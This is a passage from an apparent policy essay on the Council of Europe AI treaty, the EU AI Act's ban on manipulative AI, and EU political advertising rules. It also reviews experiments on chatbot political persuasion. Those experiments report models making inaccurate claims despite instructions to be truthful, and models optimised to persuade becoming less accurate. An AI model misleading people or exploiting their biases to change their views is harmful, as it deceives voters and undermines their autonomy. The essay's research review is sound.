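Article 5 of the treaty requires each party to have measures that "seek to protect" its democratic processes where AI is involved, including people's access to public debate and "their ability to freely form opinions" (Council of Europe, 2024). Once the treaty is in force, parties will have to try to protect the ability to form opinions, which the declaration treats as a right, but individuals will not be able to claim it as a new right under the article.

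The obligation is also loose. The official explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) gives two examples of what a state might do in the public sector, which are to protect elections against foreign cyber-attacks and to address the spread of false information. Neither has much to do with profiling or personalised persuasion. The report also says that the article does not change existing standards on freedom of expression, such as those on political advertising. A government that allows unrestricted micro-targeting could therefore argue that it already complies.

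According to the treaty's commentary, the drafters included a duty to respect individual autonomy partly because of AI's capacity for "imitation and manipulation". The treaty itself does not use the word "manipulation".

Several of the declaration's requests have counterparts in the treaty. Parties must seek to ensure public discussion of important questions about AI, and they must promote digital literacy. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, they must also report on what they have done, which provides the follow-up that the declaration lacked.

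The main uncertainty is how the treaty will apply to companies. Each party must apply it to public authorities and to private actors working for them. For other private actors, each party must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures". Ukraine, for example, has declared that it will take other measures. The choice matters for micro-targeting because a political party that buys advertisements from a platform is usually a private actor dealing with another private actor. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, relates the treaty's treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated it.

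The treaty was not in force in early December 2026. It can take effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states, and a further wait of at least three months. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but signing does not bind a state to the treaty's obligations. As of 1 September, the treaty register in the Dutch government's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie* listed only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. Even if four states had ratified later in September, the treaty could not have taken effect before January 2027. PACE, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, has urged governments to ratify the treaty so that it can enter into force quickly.

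### Who has used the declaration

The treaty's explanatory report provides the best evidence that the declaration influenced later law. It lists seven sets of documents that the negotiators took into account. The declaration comes first, ahead of the AI principles adopted by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but the list appears to be roughly chronological, so the order does not indicate importance. The list also does not show that any particular clause came from the declaration. The phrase about forming opinions is the most likely candidate, but the commentary on that clause explains it in terms of people's capacity to form opinions and to affect decisions made on their behalf, without mentioning the declaration.

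The other clear official citation is in the Venice Commission's 2019 report on digital technologies and elections, which quotes the ministers on political redlining and fair elections. The Commission wrote the report with the Council of Europe directorate that Kleijssen led, which included MSI-AUT's secretariat. The citation therefore shows that the organisation was using its own text, and is little evidence of the declaration's influence elsewhere.

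Evidence of influence on EU law is weaker still. Officials from the European Commission and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency attended MSI-AUT's meeting in March 2019, so people in Brussels knew of its work. But the EU was also doing its own research. *Regulatory divergences in the draft AI act* (2022), from the European Parliamentary Research Service, examined manipulative AI along with social scoring and biometric systems. Similar wording in the two organisations' texts may only mean that both were responding to the same worries. The treaty's negotiators also took the EU's AI Act into account, so the documented influence between those two texts is that of the Act on the treaty.

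### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

In the AI Act, adopted in June 2024, the EU drew in binding law the line between persuasion and manipulation that the ministers had left open. Article 5 prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that meets a series of conditions, all of which must be present:

- **Technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. A parallel ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
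- **Distortion.** The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially. For the first ban, this means appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they would not otherwise have taken.
- **Harm.** The distortion causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Under the declaration, by contrast, any one of the three marks of manipulation is enough. The Act's much narrower version avoids the objection about ordinary advertising because it requires significant harm. A shop that uses an algorithm to time its "only three left" notices may exploit a cognitive bias, but persuading someone to buy shoes they don't need does not cause significant harm.

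The invented burglary advertisement, aimed at anxious people at one in the morning, is a harder case. Using a hidden model to find when people are most worried might well count as a purposefully manipulative technique. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities probably does not apply, because ordinary anxiety is neither a disability nor a social or economic situation. The party certainly wants to change how people vote, but it is less clear that anyone suffers significant harm. The Act's preamble refers in particular to harm to physical and psychological health and to financial interests, and a person who votes differently has usually suffered neither. The words "in particular" leave room for other harms, so a court could decide that steering a vote is harmful in itself, though the wording does not require that conclusion.

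If a gambling company used the same model to find people in debt and offer them bets at one in the morning, the case for a ban would be far stronger, because the vulnerability is economic and the likely harm is financial. So Article 5 protects people better as consumers than as voters, although the ministers were especially worried about voters.

The Act deals with elections mainly through a different category, high-risk systems. These are lawful, but their developers must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. The category includes AI systems intended to influence an election or how people vote, but not tools that campaigns use only for organisation and whose output voters never see. The high-risk duties did not yet apply in December 2026.

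The European Commission issued guidelines on the ban in February 2025, after a four-week consultation. They distinguish manipulation, which is usually covert and undermines autonomy, from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and lets people decide freely. This is close to the guidance the ministers had wanted, but they had asked for open-ended public debate, and it came instead from officials consulting interested parties. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what Article 5 means.

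The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and since August 2025 companies have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) covers a separate set of rules for AI models. The ban's effect is hard to judge because a company that drops a manipulative design before launch has no reason to announce it.

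When the EU ratified the Framework Convention, it declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to companies through the AI Act, which contains the ban, and that other EU laws might contribute. If the Act remains the main way of applying the treaty to companies, the ban's harm condition will limit how much the treaty protects voters in the EU.

### The rules on political advertising

The more effective EU law for voters is Regulation 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, most of which has applied since 10 October 2025. It restricts how campaigns use data, so a regulator does not have to show that an advertisement manipulated or harmed anyone.

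Online political advertisers may use personal data for targeting only if they collected the data from the person concerned and that person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. They may not profile people using specially protected data, such as health, ethnicity or political opinions, even with consent. They also may not target anyone who is more than a year below voting age. Every political advertisement must carry a label showing who paid for it and whether it is targeted, with more detail in a linked notice. Fines can reach 6 per cent of a company's annual turnover or a sponsor's annual budget.

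The burglary advertisement would clearly break these rules. The party relied on phone use and search histories, which people had not provided for political advertising. A profile of someone's anxiety may also count as health data. This comes close to the objective test Teo suggested for manipulation.

The regulation also has the limits of data protection law. Its targeting rules do not apply to a campaign that picks a district because of the night-shift workers who live there, since that campaign needs no personal data. And the regulation does not remedy political redlining, because it does not require campaigns to reach the people they usually ignore.

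The regulation's most visible early effect was that the largest sellers of online political advertising left the market. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling political advertisements in the EU before the rules applied, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, followed in July 2025. Both companies said the regulation was too uncertain or difficult to carry out. Their withdrawal ended paid political micro-targeting on those platforms more thoroughly than the law required. Small parties lost a cheap way to find supporters, as Baiocco had predicted they would under a ban on targeting.

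Parties can still publish ordinary posts on the same platforms, and ranking algorithms still determine who sees them. If a party cannot pay to reach undecided voters, it has more reason to write whatever the algorithm will spread. The regulation's consent rule does not cover that ranking, but another EU law, the Digital Services Act, does, mainly by requiring the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems pose to elections. So the change may have made the problem of optimisation, from paragraph 7 of the declaration, more important.

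## What experiments show about targeted and automated persuasion

The ministers' warning depends on three factual claims: that ordinary data reveal intimate traits, that messages fitted to those traits change behaviour more than general messages do, and that machines can influence opinions at scale, sometimes without people noticing. In February 2019 the evidence for the first claim was good, the evidence for the second was disputed, and language models that could hold a political conversation did not yet exist. Later experiments support the worry about machines much more strongly than the worry about micro-targeting.

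### The evidence in 2019

Psychologists already knew that a computer can estimate someone's personality from their clicks. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* reports that an algorithm given 300 Facebook "likes" judges a person's personality more accurately than their spouse does. This is good evidence for the claim about inference, although personality is less sensitive than debt or illness.

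Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, used such inferences to sell things. Facebook did not let advertisers choose people by personality, so the researchers found likes that were typical of extraverts ("Making People Laugh") or introverts ("Stargate") and aimed advertisements at people who had them. The largest of their three experiments showed 3.1 million women advertisements for a British beauty retailer that either fitted their presumed personality or did not. Of every 100,000 women, about 15 bought something after a fitting advertisement and 10 after a misfitting one, an increase of about 50 per cent but only five extra purchases. The women clicked on both kinds equally often.

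In 2018 Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson criticized this design in the same journal. Facebook's software is designed to show each advertisement to the users most likely to respond, so the two groups of women may have differed in more than personality. Matz and colleagues got the same result after allowing for age, but the groups could still have differed in other ways. Delivery was uneven in their second experiment, for a crossword app, where the advertisement written for people open to new experiences reached 29,277 of them and 8,926 of the others.

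Comparing a fitted advertisement with a misfitted one can also make the fitted one look more effective than it is, because the misfitted one may put people off. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports that donation appeals fitted to the wrong person did worst in both of its studies, while correctly fitted appeals beat general ones in only one. Matz and colleagues used an ordinary advertisement as the comparison only in their third experiment, for a puzzle game, where the tailored version raised installations from 32 to 37 per 10,000 people, a smaller gain than in the first two.

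Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments on American campaigns and added nine new ones. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had zero effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. They found two exceptions. Contact long before election day had an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect faded. Campaigns could also persuade people when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested unusually heavily in finding persuadable voters.

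In the second exception, the canvassing organisation Working America ran early experiments to learn which voters responded, then used the results to decide whom to contact, but not what to say to them. In one state this brought 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters from polls and intuition, according to Kalla and Broockman's *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* (2017). This targeting is closer to the ministers' concern about political redlining than to their concern about personalised manipulation.

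### What a personal profile adds

Language models made it easy to write a different message for every voter. The best-known test of whether this works is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people held short online debates with either another participant or GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Half of the opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

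When GPT-4 had the profile, its odds of leaving people in greater agreement with its side were 81 per cent higher than a human opponent's. This means that when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64 per cent of the time. Having the same information did not make human opponents detectably more persuasive.

The original article reported a statistically significant difference between GPT-4 with the profile and GPT-4 without it. In their *Author Correction* (2026), published in September, Salvi and colleagues traced this result to a calculation error. The corrected p-value is 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the plausible range runs from slightly lower odds with the profile to more than double. The experiment therefore supports the claim that GPT-4 with a profile argued better than people did, but leaves open how much the profile contributed.

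Larger experiments suggest that personalisation contributes little. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues, 707 in all, with one of 19 models. They tested three kinds of personalisation, including telling the model what the person thought and why, and training it on conversations labelled with personal data. On a 100-point scale of agreement, personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than one.

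Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in the United States. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* tested messages about immigration on 1,862 people and messages about teachers' political views in the classroom on 1,819. The persuasive messages moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, but those fitted to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than general ones, even though the samples were large enough to detect a difference of two points. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, GPT-4's correctly targeted messages also had no advantage over its best untargeted message.

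However, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* that personalised messages written by ChatGPT were more influential than non-personalised ones across four studies with 1,788 people in total.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers measured. Matz and colleagues relied partly on people's ratings of how persuasive a message was, and someone can admire a message without changing their mind. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) therefore treats the two as separate outcomes, citing experiments in which a chatbot's style changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their donations. Differences in measurement can't fully explain the disagreement, because the ChatGPT studies also measured what people were willing to pay or donate.

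Personalisation again had the smaller effect in a study of repeated chatbot use. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. How close they felt to the model and how useful they found it changed mainly because they kept using it, whether or not it had information about them. Five days of relationship advice is only weak evidence about a year of political conversation, so personal data might still matter more over a longer period.

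### Conversation and the number of claims

Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters during the 2024 American presidential campaign and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. More than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes to a model arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. They describe such effects as durable.

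The shift of 3.9 points is on a 100-point scale and does not mean that 3.9 per cent of voters changed sides. A Trump supporter whose rating of Harris's side rises from 20 to 24 is still a Trump supporter, and only people near the middle of the scale would be likely to switch.

The British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues show more clearly what conversation itself adds. Talking to a model moved people 2.9 to 3.6 points more than reading a 200-word message by the same model, seven or eight times the gain from personalisation. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than the simple instruction. About 40% of the effect remained a month later.

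Accuracy fell, though. Another model rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate, but the rate for one version of GPT-4o dropped from 78 to 62 per cent when the researchers told it to use information. According to Nature Asia (2025), Lin and colleagues also found inaccuracies, more in some models than in others, despite explicit instructions to be truthful.

Argyle and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear advantage for conversation over a single message. Their samples were large enough to detect a gain of three points, so sample size does not explain the conflict. In one of their two types of conversation, the model mostly asked questions and offered no new information, which would explain the weak result if persuasion depends mostly on facts. The other type did contain arguments, so part of the conflict remains unexplained.

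The strongest evidence on facts comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In four experiments with 6,923 people, they compared leading AI models with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

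The researchers then made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the models lost their advantage over debaters who had trained against the AI. In a separate test with real money, a model increased donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, and canvassers increased them by 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. If people who had an unrelated chat rated a policy at 50 out of 100 on average, those who had the persuasive conversation would rate it at about 63 straight afterwards, and at about 52 when the researchers contacted them again five to ten months later. By then, the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation.

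These results are awkward for a declaration centred on micro-targeting. A chatbot can persuade strangers without having profiles of them, so rules on personal data, including the EU's consent rule for political advertising, would not stop it. But a chatbot that starts with no information about people still adapts to what they say, so someone who mentions high rents will get an answer about rents. Perhaps profiles add little because people reveal what matters to them as they talk, though this would not explain why profiles also did little to make single messages more persuasive.

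The declaration's description of optimisation, in paragraph 7, has held up better. Hackenburg and colleagues used this kind of optimisation in 2025. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind most, then had it choose among at least 12 candidates at each turn. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and 2.2 percentage points less accurate. A small model improved enough to match a much larger commercial one.

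### When persuasion becomes manipulation

A changed opinion does not show that anyone violated a person's autonomy. Someone who reads accurate facts, thinks about them and moves ten points on an opinion scale has decided independently. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, but it calls persuasion a legitimate part of democracy. It attributes the risk to particular uses, such as foreign interference, exploiting vulnerable people and spreading misinformation widely.

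False claims come closest to manipulation in these experiments, and people rarely noticed them. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied. People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from accurate ones. But the persuasion does not seem to come from falsehood. When researchers told a model in 2025 to invent information, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. True claims "can still mislead by omission", David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 papers, said in a statement published by AIhub.

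Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why more claims persuade more. Each claim may add evidence, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument a person cares about, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The first two are ordinary persuasion. The third is a mental shortcut, and a system that relied on it would arguably meet the ministers' criterion of exploiting cognitive biases. The data fit all three explanations, so even if the claims were accurate, the 13-point shift may or may not be manipulation.

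To test autonomy, researchers would have to tell people how the system had chosen its arguments, then ask whether they stood by their new opinion. Salvi and colleagues did not measure opinions again after revealing the opponent's identity.

Persuasion worked without secrecy. Participants in the experiment by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and about three in four people who debated GPT-4 recognised it as a machine. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* describes a pop-up that appeared when a political message matched the reader's personality suspiciously well, but matched messages kept their advantage. This is discouraging for the declaration's request for public awareness, although people who know about a technique and still agree may simply find the argument good. Knowing a model's political leaning may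 help more than knowing how it works, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that models persuade less when people see them as biased.

People could read every message in these experiments, so the results neither support nor refute the ministers' claim about subliminal persuasion. The closest case is the hidden adaptation studied in *Sensed but Not Told*, in which a model responds to people's physiological signals. There, people can see the message but not the reason for it.

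### From survey experiments to elections

Researchers pay participants to talk to the chatbots. In the 2026 experiments, people discussed a political issue, often one they had not chosen, for a median of 14 minutes, whereas a voter at home can leave within seconds. Science Media Centre Spain also points out that the participants had volunteered, so they may differ from the people a campaign most wants to reach.

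A chatbot's effect on an electorate depends as much on how many voters talk to it as on how far it moves each of them. If 5 per cent of voters had a conversation and each moved 3.9 points, the average across the electorate would change by only 0.2 points. Participants in these experiments heard only one side, but in a real campaign a rival's chatbot could cancel some of that change.

Changing people's opinions also does not necessarily change their votes. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which a conversation's effect on attitudes did not predict its effect on political action. Their donation experiment shows that a model can change behaviour, but giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller step than abandoning a party. Research on older campaigning found a similar gap. Advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020 moved opinion slightly in experiments, while Kalla and Broockman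 estimated from field evidence that the average effect on candidate choice was zero.

Survey experiments could also underestimate the risk. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, and some campaigns reportedly already use AI to exchange text messages with voters. The effect of one conversation in spring may mostly fade by autumn, but no experiment has established whether the effects of dozens of conversations over a year would accumulate. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign voters or districts to repeated contact during a real campaign and follow them to election day.
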